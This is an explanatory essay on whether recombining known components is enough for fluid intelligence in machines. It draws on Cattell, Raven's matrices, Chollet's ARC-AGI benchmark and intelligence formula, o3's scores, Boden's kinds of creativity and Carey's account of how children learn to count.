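# Is recombining known components enough for fluid intelligence in machines?

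## Fluid intelligence and the question about recombination

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems for which one has no ready-made method. Psychologists contrast it with crystallised intelligence, the use of knowledge and skills one has already learned. The two terms date from the 1940s and were long used mainly in the study of human test scores. AI researchers have since borrowed them to describe how well a system handles a task for which neither it nor its developers were prepared, which they find hard to measure.

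People bring existing knowledge to any new problem. Someone assembling an unfamiliar piece of furniture, for example, has handled screws, panels and diagrams before, and what is new is mostly how they go together. Some researchers think that all adaptation to new problems is recombination, in which the solver takes pieces of knowledge it already has, called components or primitives, and arranges them in a way that is new to it. Others think that general reasoning also requires the solver to form entirely new concepts. If recombination is enough, a machine with a large stock of components and a good way of searching through their combinations has most of what it needs. Otherwise, it will fall short of what people can learn.

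### Cattell's distinction

Raymond Cattell introduced the terms fluid and crystallised ability in a 1943 paper on testing the intelligence of adults. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) quotes his definitions. Cattell defined fluid ability as "a purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations between any fundaments", where fundaments are the things compared. It grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallised ability consists of habits of discrimination that a person formed long ago in a particular field. Fluid ability originally produced those habits, but they no longer require fresh insight.

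Brown argues from letters between Cattell and Donald Hebb that Cattell took the idea from Hebb and renamed it. Hebb had been testing patients in Montreal after brain surgery. One, a 30-year-old man who had had surgery on his right temporal lobe, scored one and a half standard deviations above the mean on language tests but below the mean on nonverbal tests. Hebb concluded from such work that people may need intellectual power to find a better response for the first time, but not necessarily to keep producing it.

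So the boundary between the two kinds of intelligence moves as a person learns. What they work out by fluid ability becomes stored knowledge, which they can use as a component in solving later problems. A child who has just grasped what "twice as many" means has to think about it, while an adult uses the idea when thinking about something else.

Later definitions leave the question about recombination open. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, the most widely recognised theory of human abilities, fluid intelligence deals with problems that people cannot solve "solely through previously learned schemes and algorithms" (*Fluid Intelligence in Children with Learning Disabilities*). The word "solely" allows learned schemes to contribute much of the solution. In *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*, Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell (2017) quote a definition that lists concept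 formation among the operations of fluid ability, alongside inductive and deductive reasoning. Test designers use this term modestly, so its inclusion is weak evidence that fluid ability needs more than recombination. In the harder items of the Concept Formation test in the well-known Woodcock–Johnson battery, people must find a rule that joins visible features by "and" or "or", which most AI researchers would class as recombination.

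### Matrix puzzles

John Raven, a student of the psychologist Charles Spearman, devised the standard measure of fluid intelligence. Spearman believed in one central intellectual ability, *g*, which he thought involved working out the relations between things. Raven's puzzles come close to testing that directly. Each shows a three-by-three grid with the bottom right entry missing, and the test-taker picks the missing entry from eight alternatives.

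*What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) describes an easy puzzle. Every row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square in some order, with lines running through each shape. The lines are dark in one entry, striped in another and clear in the third. They are vertical in the top row, horizontal in the middle row and oblique in the bottom row. The bottom row already has a triangle and a diamond, and striped and clear lines, so the missing entry is a square with dark oblique lines. Harder puzzles use more rules or less obvious ones. On the version for able adults, accuracy drops from 90% to 10% over the course of the test, according to *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*.

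The puzzles need no reading and little knowledge from school. More importantly, people who do well on them tend to do well on other complex reasoning tests, whatever the subject. When psychologists in the 1980s mapped the correlations among many tests, Raven's was in the middle, and simpler verbal, numerical and spatial tests formed separate clusters towards the edge. Kyllonen and colleagues count matrix puzzles and number series among the best measures of fluid ability, but advise against using Raven's test as the only measure.

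All this assumes that the problems are new to the solver. Carpenter and colleagues point out that Raven's puzzles would become routine with enough practice or instruction. One can more or less rely on the problems being new to people, but not to machines.

### From skill to learning: the ARC grids

Chollet (2019) takes up this difficulty in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Thomas Evans's program ANALOGY solved geometric analogies from intelligence tests in the 1960s, but in Chollet's view the developer had solved them and written the solution down as a program. The same goes for any skill a program has. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, which takes a general ability to learn. A chess program can play well without that ability, because its developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

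Chollet therefore proposes to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The measure has to account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks depart from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Chollet presents this as a useful definition for research, not as the only valid one.

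The paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI Series*, a guide from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, says the test targets fluid intelligence and gives reasons for excluding crystallised intelligence. In versions 1 and 2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average in the original set. The same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid in each pair. The solver then gets a new input and has to build the whole output, including its height and width. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right. The 2019 rules allowed three attempts; *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) gives the current number as two.

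Every task has its own rule, and some tasks are hidden so that developers can't work out the answers beforehand. The tasks are meant to require only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge. A solver may need to see that adjoining cells form an object, that objects persist when something covers them, or that some things move as if towards a goal. It may also need to count, compare sizes, and recognise symmetry or containment. Chollet concedes that nobody has settled exactly which knowledge people are born with, and that overlap among the tasks might allow shortcuts. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but requires longer chains of steps, each applied to the result of the one before. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with interactive games.

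### One task worked through

An invented task illustrates recombination in this setting. Its rule is "keep the largest object and paint it the colour of the smallest". In the demonstration below, B stands for blue, G for green, R for red, and a dot for an empty cell.

```
input              output
. . . . . . .      . . . . . . .
. B B B . . .      . R R R . . .
. B B B . . R      . R R R . . .
. B . . . . .      . R . . . . .
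. . . . G G .      . . . . . . .
. . . . G . .      . . . . . . .
. . . . . . .      . . . . . . .
```

The blue object has seven cells, the green one three and the red one a single cell. Only the blue shape survives, and it turns red. As a program the rule takes four lines:

```
objects = find-objects(grid)
big     = largest(objects, size)
small   = smallest(objects, size)
output  = paint(big, colour(small))
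```

Here *find-objects* groups touching cells of the same colour, *size* counts the cells in an object, and *largest* and *smallest* select the objects with the most and fewest cells. *Colour* returns an object's colour, and *paint* draws an object in a given colour on an otherwise empty grid.

A solver with some experience of grid puzzles may well have all six components already. It may have seen "keep the largest object" in one task and "paint everything the colour of the smallest object" in another. The only new thing in the program is the arrangement, in which the smallest object contributes its colour and then disappears.

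The solver still has to find the right program. Suppose it searches only rules of the form "keep object X and paint it the colour of object Y", and can pick each object as the largest, smallest, leftmost, rightmost, topmost or bottommost. That gives 36 programs. Six of them produce the output above, because the blue object is the largest, leftmost and topmost, and the red one is both the smallest and the rightmost. A second demonstration, with the largest object at the bottom right and the smallest at the top left, leaves only one program. In 2019, Chollet sketched a similar solver with a language of core-knowledge functions, a search that would "reuse and recombine subprograms" from earlier tasks, and a preference for simple or likely programs among those that fit. He did not expect simplicity alone to pick the right one.

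The example looks clear-cut because it started with a list of components. Without *find-objects*, the solver has only single cells, their colours, a check for whether two cells touch, and the ability to repeat a step. It has no concept of an object, but it can start from one cell and keep adding touching cells of the same colour until none are left. A solver that finds this procedure and keeps it has gained an abstraction, a single concept that covers squares, lines and irregular blobs, though it has only rearranged components it already had. Much of the dispute is about which of these descriptions matters.

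### Three questions that run together

People who argue about recombination are often asking different questions, such as whether it counts as reasoning, whether it explains human fluid intelligence, or whether a machine that can only recombine could learn everything a person can.

Whether recombination counts as fluid intelligence depends largely on the standard applied. People who agree on every task a system will solve can still disagree about whether a search that narrows 36 programs down to one is inference or mere elimination. It is a factual question, however, whether the system put the components together for this task or its training data already contained that arrangement.

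Some evidence from psychology supports the idea that recombination explains human fluid intelligence. Carpenter and colleagues recorded the eye movements and spoken comments of 12 students working on 34 of Raven's problems. The students broke each problem into parts and found its rules one at a time, roughly ten seconds apart in problems with two rules and 24 seconds apart in problems with three. The number of rules accounted for 57% of the variance in error rates between problems. In another experiment, with 45 students, errors on Raven's test correlated at 0.77 with errors on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The researchers had taught everyone the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi beforehand, so discovering it cannot explain the correlation. The explanation is probably that both tasks require keeping track of goals and subgoals, although Carpenter and colleagues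 acknowledge that applying the strategy also takes some abstraction.

Later experiments in Cambridge point to the same conclusion. *A core cognitive operation in problem solving and intelligence* (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, 2021) reports that standard problems became "trivially easy" when people received them already split into parts. If the parts are easy but the whole is hard, the difficulty lies in taking the problem apart and organising the pieces, which is roughly what a recombination account would predict.

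But the work on Raven's test also shows what that account may leave unexplained. Carpenter and colleagues wrote two computer models, one that performs like the median student in their sample and one that performs like the best. Both models had the types of rule built in and only needed to recognise which ones applied. Carpenter and colleagues justify this by arguing that all the students could describe nearly all of the rules on at least some problems. The exception was the rule that a feature appears in two entries of a row and is missing from the third. Knowing that rule did seem to separate stronger students from weaker ones, and the researchers had to write it into the better model themselves. The models therefore do little to explain how a person first learns a rule.

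Carpenter and colleagues raise a further difficulty that applies well beyond their own models. Intelligence tests measure differences between people, so an ability that everyone has to about the same degree does not show up in the correlations, however necessary it may be. If all adults were equally good at forming new concepts, differences in Raven scores would not reveal that ability.

The remaining question is what a machine could learn, and answering the other two does not settle it. A matrix puzzle takes minutes and mostly uses rules that students already know. Carpenter and colleagues remark that even the most difficult rule in Raven's test does not seem very abstract compared with what people learn in physics or political science. Recombination might therefore be sufficient for fluid intelligence, in that it accounts for what the tests measure, but insufficient for general intelligence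 if learning introductory mechanics requires something more. Conversely, a machine might learn everything that people can by recombining components that people do not have, even if human fluid intelligence works in some other way.

Research reviewed by Kyllonen and colleagues suggests that in people, fluid and general ability are the same ability or very nearly so. That finding comes from comparing human beings, who learn in broadly similar ways, so it need not carry over to a machine, for much the same reason that skill at chess does not. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans", and such a system would have to handle the mechanics course as well as the grids.

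There are four views on whether recombination is enough. Its defenders hold that adapting to a new problem requires only a good stock of components and an efficient way of assembling them for the task. Opponents reply that people also form concepts that they could not express by any combination of old ones, and that general intelligence depends on this ability. A third group doubts that present machines recombine as much as their scores suggest, and attributes much of their success to retrieving solutions close to ones in the training data. A fourth group doubts the distinction between recombining old concepts and forming new ones, because a combination that a system names, stores and reuses looks very much like a new concept.

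## The case that recombination is enough

In December 2024 a new OpenAI model, o3, scored far higher on ARC-AGI than any language model had before. Chollet's commentary on the result, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024), contains the shortest statement of the recombination view. Chollet argues that to adapt to novelty, a system needs knowledge, meaning "a set of reusable functions or programs to draw upon", and the ability to recombine those functions into a new program that models the task.

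Chollet thought that large language models had more than enough knowledge but lacked the ability to recombine it. He pictured such a model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. In this picture, a prompt retrieves one program, and the model applies it to the input.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had pressed him on this view earlier that year, in the interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Patel gave an example of a school problem: in a class of 30, one fifth of the students are 12 years old, one third are 13 and one tenth are 11, so how many are some other age? Models solved 95% of such problems, and Patel thought they must be reasoning because they had to combine several calculations. Chollet replied that "reasoning" has two meanings. It can mean recognising the type of problem, recalling a template for it and filling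 in the new numbers. It can also mean having no template and building a program on the spot from pieces of known programs. Chollet counts only the second as fluid intelligence, and considers it much harder.

Patel then pointed out that children also spend years drilling algebra. Chollet agreed and said that reasoning needs memory, since nobody can build a program without building blocks. But he denied that a large enough memory could replace reasoning. The space of possible tasks is infinite and the world keeps changing, so no training set covers everything a system will meet. Many insects get by on fixed behaviour because their surroundings are predictable enough. If ours were too, he argues, evolution would have encoded the right behaviour in our genes and we would not need intelligence.

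The line between retrieving and recombining is less sharp than this suggests. One of Chollet's own examples of retrieval is a request to explain how to sort a list in Python and to "answer like a pirate". On his account, the model looks up the sorting method and then applies a program for changing style. That already combines two components, though in a shallow way, and Knoop and Chollet (2024) accept in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that there is a spectrum between retrieving and recombining.

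### The kaleidoscope hypothesis

Recombination can only work if new situations consist largely of old parts. In *Future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet proposes that they do, and calls this the kaleidoscope hypothesis. A kaleidoscope turns a few glass beads into endless patterns by reflecting them in mirrors. Chollet suggests that experience also seems endlessly new but could be described with a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning". For example, someone from the 17th century who saw a jet plane might call it a large, loud metal bird that doesn't flap its wings. A shopper in an unfamiliar supermarket finds the milk by thinking of other supermarkets.

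The chapter also explains where the components come from, which the December statement takes for granted. It describes intelligence as acquiring abstractions from experience and recombining them as needed. So even the best-known defender of recombination doesn't think a fixed stock of components is enough. Whether "recombination" is the right name for his view depends on how a system acquires new components, and he describes two ways.

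In value-centric abstraction, the system compares things by how similar they are. Someone who sees many beetles will notice that some look more alike than others, and will gradually form a few prototypes, each an average of many beetles. They can then match a new beetle to the nearest prototype and guess whether it bites. According to Chollet, perception and intuition work like this, and so do neural networks. The method is quick and approximate, and needs many examples.

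Program-centric abstraction means finding exactly the same structure in different things. Suppose two programs both find the objects in a grid and pick the largest, but one then deletes it and the other paints it red. Replacing the last step with a blank gives a general program for doing something to the largest object. Two examples are enough to produce this program, and it works on any grid for which the original two worked. Chollet attributes reasoning and planning to this kind of abstraction.

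Neural networks and ordinary code are each poor at some tasks the other does well. A neural network can learn to sort lists of five numbers, but it needs a great deal of data, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be retrained for lists of ten. A few lines of ordinary code can sort a list of any length. Neural networks are better at recognising handwritten digits. Chollet estimates that a programmer who avoided machine learning might write thousands of lines, including functions for features such as closed loops, and get 90% of the digits right.

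In both cases the system builds the new abstraction from material it already has. A prototype averages features the system could already detect, and the program with a blank in it contains only operations already in the language. So defenders of recombination can accept that people keep gaining abstractions. In their view, a person gains one by comparing old combinations and keeping what they share. Researchers call this step library learning when a program does it.

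### Searching without trying everything

A system with a good stock of functions still has to find the right combination, and the number of combinations grows very fast. In a language with 100 functions, there are 100 million ways to apply four functions in sequence and ten thousand trillion ways to apply eight. Trying every program therefore works only when the programs are short, but it does better on ARC-AGI than one might expect. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden tasks this way, and that all of that year's entries together solved 49%.

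Knoop and Chollet propose to guide the search with a learned sense of what is promising. They compare this to chess. A good player could never finish calculating every line of play, so the player uses intuition from earlier games to choose a few, then calculates those move by move because intuition alone would be unreliable.

On a grid puzzle, such a system might first use a neural network to rank the available functions based on the demonstration pairs. In the task from the previous section, where the largest object takes the colour of the smallest, one shape reappears in the output in a new colour, so the network would rank functions for selecting and painting objects highly, and rotations low. The search then assembles programs from the highest-ranked functions, runs each on the demonstration inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs. It discards or tries to repair programs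 that fail, and applies one that succeeds to the test input.

If the right function is always among the network's top five, the search has to consider only 625 four-step programs instead of 100 million, and about 390,000 eight-step programs. The number still grows fivefold with each step, instead of a hundredfold. And if the network leaves out a function that the solution needs, the search will never find that solution. The system's success therefore depends on how well the network picks functions for tasks unlike those it learned from, and whether it can do this well is the question at issue.

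Results from 2024 give the idea moderate support. Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 2,000 Python programs for each task and tested them on the task's demonstrations. This method solved 43% of tasks, and accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of programs grew by the same factor. Chollet and colleagues estimated that the method would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%. They also conceded that guided search did not yet clearly beat blind search when both used similar amounts of compute.

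Test-time training is another way to recombine. A neural network adjusts its weights using the demonstration pairs of the task at hand, then predicts the output grid directly. Chollet and colleagues place this at the opposite end of a scale from program search. Program search combines a few general functions in long chains, whereas test-time training combines a vast number of specialised ones shallowly. They did not test this interpretation by examining what changes inside the network, but it is attractive because it would explain with one idea why two such different methods both did well.

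### Chollet's formula

The formula in Chollet's 2019 paper quantifies intelligence, which he defines as efficiency in acquiring skills. It builds on algorithmic complexity, a measure of how much information something contains. The complexity of a string of symbols *s*, written *H(s)*, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *H(s | r)* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *s* given *r* as input. If *r* contains most of the information needed to produce *s*, *H(s | r)* is small.

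In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

```
intelligence = average, over all tasks T in the scope, of

   value(T) × skill(T) × sum over C of  prob(C) × GD / (P + E)
```

The scope is the range of tasks one wants to judge the system on. *Value* is how much one cares about a task, which Chollet admits is subjective, and *skill* is the level that counts as having solved it. *C* is a curriculum, one possible course of training on the task, and *prob(C)* is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the system reaches the required skill, so a system that succeeds only some of the time gets less credit.

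The fraction at the end contains generalisation difficulty (*GD*), priors (*P*) and experience (*E*):

```
GD = H(Sol | Train, Start) / H(Sol)
P  = [ H(Sol) − H(Sol | Start) ] / H(Sol)
E  = sum over steps t of
     [ H(Sol | System_t) − H(Sol | System_t, Data_t) ] / H(Sol)
```

*Sol* is the shortest program that solves the task, *Start* is the system before training, and *Train* is the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing given both *Start* and *Train*. (Chollet describes it here as the share they explain, but the formula and the rest of the paper require the opposite.) Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before training. Experience is the total amount of relevant information that was new to the system, summed over the steps of training.

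Chollet gives a small example of why perfect performance in training may not be enough. A learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets this point right, because it keeps information that the shortest rule discards.

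In an invented example of how the fraction works, the solution is 100 bits long, the system already contains 30 of them, and the best training program would supply another 30. Generalisation difficulty is then 0.4 and priors are 0.3. A system that learns the 30 bits the first time it sees them has an experience of 0.3 and scores 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. One that has to see everything twice has an experience of 0.6 and scores 0.44. A third system, whose developers built in 90 of the 100 bits, has at most 10 left to generalise over and cannot score above 0.11, however well it performs.

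So a system scores highly if it learns to do valuable things that its training did not quite prepare it for, with little built-in knowledge and little practice. The formula does not require it to learn by recombination. A system that formed radically new concepts from a few examples would score just as well, so the formula gives no independent support to the kaleidoscope hypothesis. Chollet does take the formula as a reason to be interested in program synthesis, because the formula separates the system that writes a program from the program that performs the task.

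### Productivity and systematicity

Philosophers argued that human thought is combinatorial long before language models were tested on ARC puzzles. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) give the best-known version of the argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a critique of the neural networks of the time. They argue that mental representations have parts and a structure, as sentences do, and that the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together.

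One argument, from productivity, is that people can understand and think indefinitely many new thoughts with a finite brain. A finite stock of parts, with reusable rules for combining them, would explain this. The weakness is that nobody ever thinks infinitely many thoughts, so an opponent can say that the capacity is merely very large and that the unbounded version is an idealisation.

Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore put more weight on systematicity, which needs no such idealisation. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. We would expect this if both thoughts consist of the same three parts in a different arrangement. It would be a coincidence if each were a separate item in memory, like a line in a phrase book. Unlike native speakers, tourists who learn from phrase books can know one such sentence without being able to say the other.

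Some experimental evidence supports the premise. *Systematicity*, a study that compared people with computer models, found that people generalised from structure alone, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had claimed. Two common types of neural network did not generalise to the same degree, but a third type, designed to represent relations, did. The third type's success counts against the claim that neural networks can't match people. Critics have also questioned how systematic everyday thought is, and whether only a sentence-like structure could explain that systematicity.

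Even if the argument succeeds, it only gives a reason to think that people recombine concepts all the time. Defenders of recombination need the stronger claim that everything a person can come to think is a combination of concepts the person already had. Fodor did accept something close to that claim, but for separate reasons to do with how anyone could learn a concept at all.

### A few rules, and the difficulty of taking things apart

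Matrix puzzles offer another kind of support, because researchers can list their components. Carpenter and colleagues found that five types of rule account for almost all the problems they examined. In the first, a feature stays the same along a row. In the second, it changes by regular steps, as when the number of squares goes from one to two to three. In the third, adding or subtracting two figures produces another. In the fourth, three values, such as three shapes, each appear once in every row. In the fifth, a feature appears in two entries of a row and is absent from the other. A problem may also use the same rule for several features.

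The problems in John Raven's test range from trivial to nearly impossible, yet they seem to combine only five rules. Carpenter and colleagues also found in Raven's private notes that he had designed the problems around six characteristics that roughly match these rules. The test has few types of part because Raven built it that way, so we can't infer from it that the rest of the world does too.

The puzzles can show where people differ once the parts are few and familiar. The better of the two computer models that Carpenter and colleagues wrote has an extra rule and can also keep track of more goals at once. Without that capacity, a solver who has found one rule may lose track of it while looking for the next. Marshalek, Lohman and Snow had earlier suggested something similar, based on the scores of 241 high school students on many tests. They thought that complex tasks draw on processes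 that analyse the problem and "assemble a strategy of attack on it".

John Duncan and colleagues (2017) studied who benefits when a problem comes already split into parts. They simplified matrix puzzles until every part was trivial and there was little to remember. People had to draw the missing figure in each puzzle. One version showed the parts of each figure combined, as in an ordinary puzzle, and the other showed them separately, but both versions gave the same information. People with low fluid intelligence did badly on the combined version and far better on the separate one.

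*Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* repeats the experiment with children. They took 11.5 seconds on average before the first stroke when the figures were combined, and 6.8 seconds when the parts were separate. They then spent less time drawing the combined figures (17.7 seconds against 23.7). The researchers had expected this, because children were more likely to leave out a part of a combined figure. The longer delay before drawing suggests that the children were working out what the parts were, and the omissions suggest that they often did not finish doing so.

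These results shift the emphasis of the recombination account, because the weaker solvers apparently lacked the ability to divide the problem, and Chollet says much more about combining components than about finding them in a cluttered scene. In each experiment, the parts were also lines and shapes that the participants could recognise at once, so nobody had to divide a problem into parts for which they had no concept.

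### Recombination in o3

Chollet considered o3 the first language model to do what people do with these puzzles. It scored 75.7%, where GPT-4o had reached 5%, and he thought retrieval could not explain the jump. Making the GPT models much larger had barely moved their scores. He proposed that o3 did better because it searches when it receives a task. Models of this type write a chain of thought, a text describing the steps towards an answer, which Chollet regards as a program in ordinary language. In his reading, o3 explores many possible chains and backs out of the poor ones with the help of a second model that evaluates them. It then carries out the best chain, which is a new combination of things the model knew.

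OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked, and Chollet said that he was speculating. He noted that at the higher setting o3 produced tens of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, which he attributed to a search through an enormous number of paths. According to figures published by ARC Prize, o3 made 6 attempts at each of 100 tasks at the lower setting and produced 33.5 million tokens. At the higher setting, it made 1,024 attempts at each task and produced 5.7 billion. Both work out at about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the higher total could simply come from running the same process many more times, without any deeper search. o3 could still do a good deal of exploring and backtracking within 56,000 tokens, but the token counts don't show whether a second model was guiding it.

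Even on his own reading of o3, Chollet had two reservations. First, its programs are written in ordinary language, so o3 cannot run them to check their output, as Greenblatt could with his Python programs. Another model has to judge them, and it may be wrong on precisely the tasks that are unlike anything in its training. Second, o3 could not learn by itself to write and judge such programs. As Chollet understood it, o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled, unlike DeepMind's AlphaZero, which became expert at chess and Go by playing against itself.

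Chollet later objected to the model's inefficiency as well. *Deep Learning with Python* compares o3's performance to cracking a code with a supercomputer, and argues that the whole point of intelligence is to get results with few resources. This goes beyond his 2019 formula, which counts information and ignores computation. He noted then that a term for computation could be added, but he left it out. Under that formula, a system that learns from three examples by trying a billion programs is no less intelligent than one that finds the answer immediately.

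### Does the world consist of few parts?

The kaleidoscope hypothesis is a claim about the world as much as about minds, and it may be false. Some things people need to understand may not be combinations of things they already know. Defenders of the hypothesis have several answers to this objection.

Chollet's first argument is that no intelligence could handle a situation that had nothing in common with the past. Since people do cope with new situations, these must have something in common with old ones. He adds that the resemblances are physical facts and not just habits of thought. For example, electromagnetism behaves in some ways like gravity, and animals resemble one another because they share ancestors.

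A more technical answer draws on the No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet discusses in the 2019 paper. Averaged over every possible problem, no method does better than any other, so a method can do well on some problems only by making assumptions that suit them. The objection that recombination rests on an assumption about the world therefore applies to every alternative too. Chollet lists the assumption that the world is modular and hierarchical among those people may be born with, and regards such assumptions as the source of our ability to learn.

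He also limits the claim. Human intelligence is not universal, and a machine only needs to match it on problems that matter to people. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, have more trouble in three, and can hardly do it at all in four. If the world contains things that do not break down into familiar parts, people may fail to understand them too.

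The last answer is the strongest, because it makes the hypothesis a claim about what people can learn, which is easier to test than a claim about the universe. The others prove less than they seem to. New situations must share something with old ones, but what they share need not be a set of parts the learner already has. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that a learner must assume something, but not that this hypothesis is the right thing to assume. In one of Chollet's own examples, a teacher introduces electricity by comparing it to water in a pipe. The comparison helps, but current does not run out of a cut wire the way water runs out of a cut pipe. At some point the student has to stop thinking of electricity as a kind of water, and defenders of recombination have to explain how the student thinks of it instead.

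## The case that new concepts must be formed

A student who stops thinking of electricity as a kind of water needs another way to think of it. Recombination can explain the new concept if it is a rearrangement of ideas the student already had. But critics of the recombination view think that people sometimes form concepts that no arrangement of their old ones could express. Some also argue that a solver must decide how to describe a problem before it can combine anything, and that choosing the description may be harder than combining the parts.

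### Three kinds of creativity

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) distinguishes combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity. She counts an idea as creative if it is valuable and new to the person who has it, even if other people had it first, so her scheme covers a child's discoveries as well as a scientist's.

Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity takes place within a "conceptual space", such as a style of music or a theory of molecules, whose rules determine what is possible. The explorer follows these rules and finds possibilities that nobody had noticed. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules.

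Transformation, unlike combination and exploration, changes the set of possible answers. Boden's example is benzene. As long as chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, they could imagine longer strings but never a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé had to give up that assumption to propose that benzene was a ring. A more efficient search through the strings would not have found it. Similarly, the grid solver that considered 36 programs of the form "keep object X and paint it the colour of object Y" could never have found a program that rotates an object.

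Boden concedes that the line between exploration and transformation is not sharp. Even a trivial change to a rule allows something that was impossible before, so she counts small adjustments as exploration. Some researchers go further and describe transformation as exploration of a space of rules. She replies that explorers do not change their initial rules, though a program that rewrites its rules also needs fixed instructions for rewriting them.

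It is also easier to change the rules than to change them usefully. Karl Sims's 1991 graphics program altered its own image-generating code at random and could even put one whole program inside another. Its images often looked nothing like earlier ones, but people who tried to steer it towards certain shapes or colours were soon disappointed because unwanted features kept appearing.

A defender of recombination can accept the benzene example. Kekulé changed the space that chemists searched, but he did it by applying one familiar idea, the ring, to another. A real counterexample would be a concept that the learner could not have expressed at all before acquiring it. The psychologist Susan Carey believes that children's number concepts are of this kind.

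### How children learn to count

*Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* describes a girl of two and a half who correctly counts her crackers, "One, two, three." When her father asks how many she has, she repeats "one, two, three", and when he asks for two, she hands him all three. She knows the number words and their order, but not that they represent quantities.

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Karen Wynn studied how children learn number words by asking them to give her a given number of objects. *On the relation between grammatical number and cardinal numbers in development* describes the levels that she and later researchers found. At first, a child may hand over one object or a handful, whatever number is requested. "One-knowers" give one object for "one" and two or more for any other number. Children then learn "two", "three" and sometimes "four", always in that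 order. After that, they stop learning one word at a time and realise that counting works for every number word they know.

Carey (2011) reports in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* that middle-class American children can recite the number words in order shortly after their second birthday but take another year and a half to two years to learn how counting represents number. They learn what "two" means seven to nine months after they learn "one". She attributes the delay to what children start with. Infants can keep track of up to three objects with a separate mental symbol for each, but have no symbol for the number three. They can also compare larger quantities approximately, though not well enough to tell 10 from 11. Toddlers learn a little more from grammar, such as the difference between "a dog" and "dogs". None of these abilities lets a child represent exactly seven, so in Carey's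 view a child who learns what "seven" means gains a new concept as well as a new word.

She calls the process bootstrapping. It starts with a placeholder structure, a set of symbols whose relations to one another the learner knows before knowing what they stand for. For number, the placeholder is the memorised list of number words, which at first means no more to the child than "a, b, c, d". Meanwhile, the child works out the meanings of the first few words separately. The child links "two" to a stored mental model of two objects, and applies the word to any set whose objects can be matched one to one with those in the model. These models can represent at most three or four objects.

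"Three" is now both the third word in the list and the word for sets that match a certain model. When a child counts three objects, the last word is therefore the one that already described them. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, suggests that this coincidence prompts the child to line up the two structures, so that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object. The child then assumes that the same holds for the rest of the list. "Seven" now means one more than six, although the child never had a model of seven objects.

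Sometimes the old concepts must be replaced too. Young children have a single concept of heaviness where adults distinguish weight from density, and will say that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. Carey describes a curriculum in which pupils learn the formula "density equals weight divided by volume" when it means no more to them than "something equals something else divided by something". They give it meaning with drawings of dots in boxes, where the dots stand for weight, the boxes for volume and the dots per box for density. They also have to explain how 50 grains of rice can weigh something if one grain weighs nothing. Carey calls the child's and the adult's concepts incommensurable because beliefs stated in one set can't be expressed in the other. On this account, the student of electricity could learn the equations for current and voltage as placeholders, then give them meaning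 through several comparisons, of which water in a pipe is only one.

### Could a child count by combination alone?

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, built a computer model that learns to count without any of this. As Carey describes it, the model starts with 15 components. They include concepts for sets of one, two, three and four objects, the order of the number words, and general tools of logic. It sees sets together with the right words and tries more than 11,000 combinations of its components. It ends up with roughly this procedure:

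```
how-many(set):
   if the set has one member, answer "one"
   otherwise, remove a member and
      answer with the word after how-many(the rest)
```

For a set of three, the procedure removes two members one at a time, starts at "one" for the member that is left, and then moves two words along the list to "three". The model also learns "one", "two" and "three" in the same order as children. If children learn like this, recombination explains how they learn to count after all.

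Carey objects that nobody has shown that toddlers have the model's tools of logic, and that its designers gave it only components relevant to number. If it had to choose from everything a child knows, there would be far too many combinations to try. Whether toddlers have those tools is an open empirical question. Carey accepts that if children have enough logic to construct the whole numbers, she would have to withdraw the claim that learning to count lets them express more than they could before.

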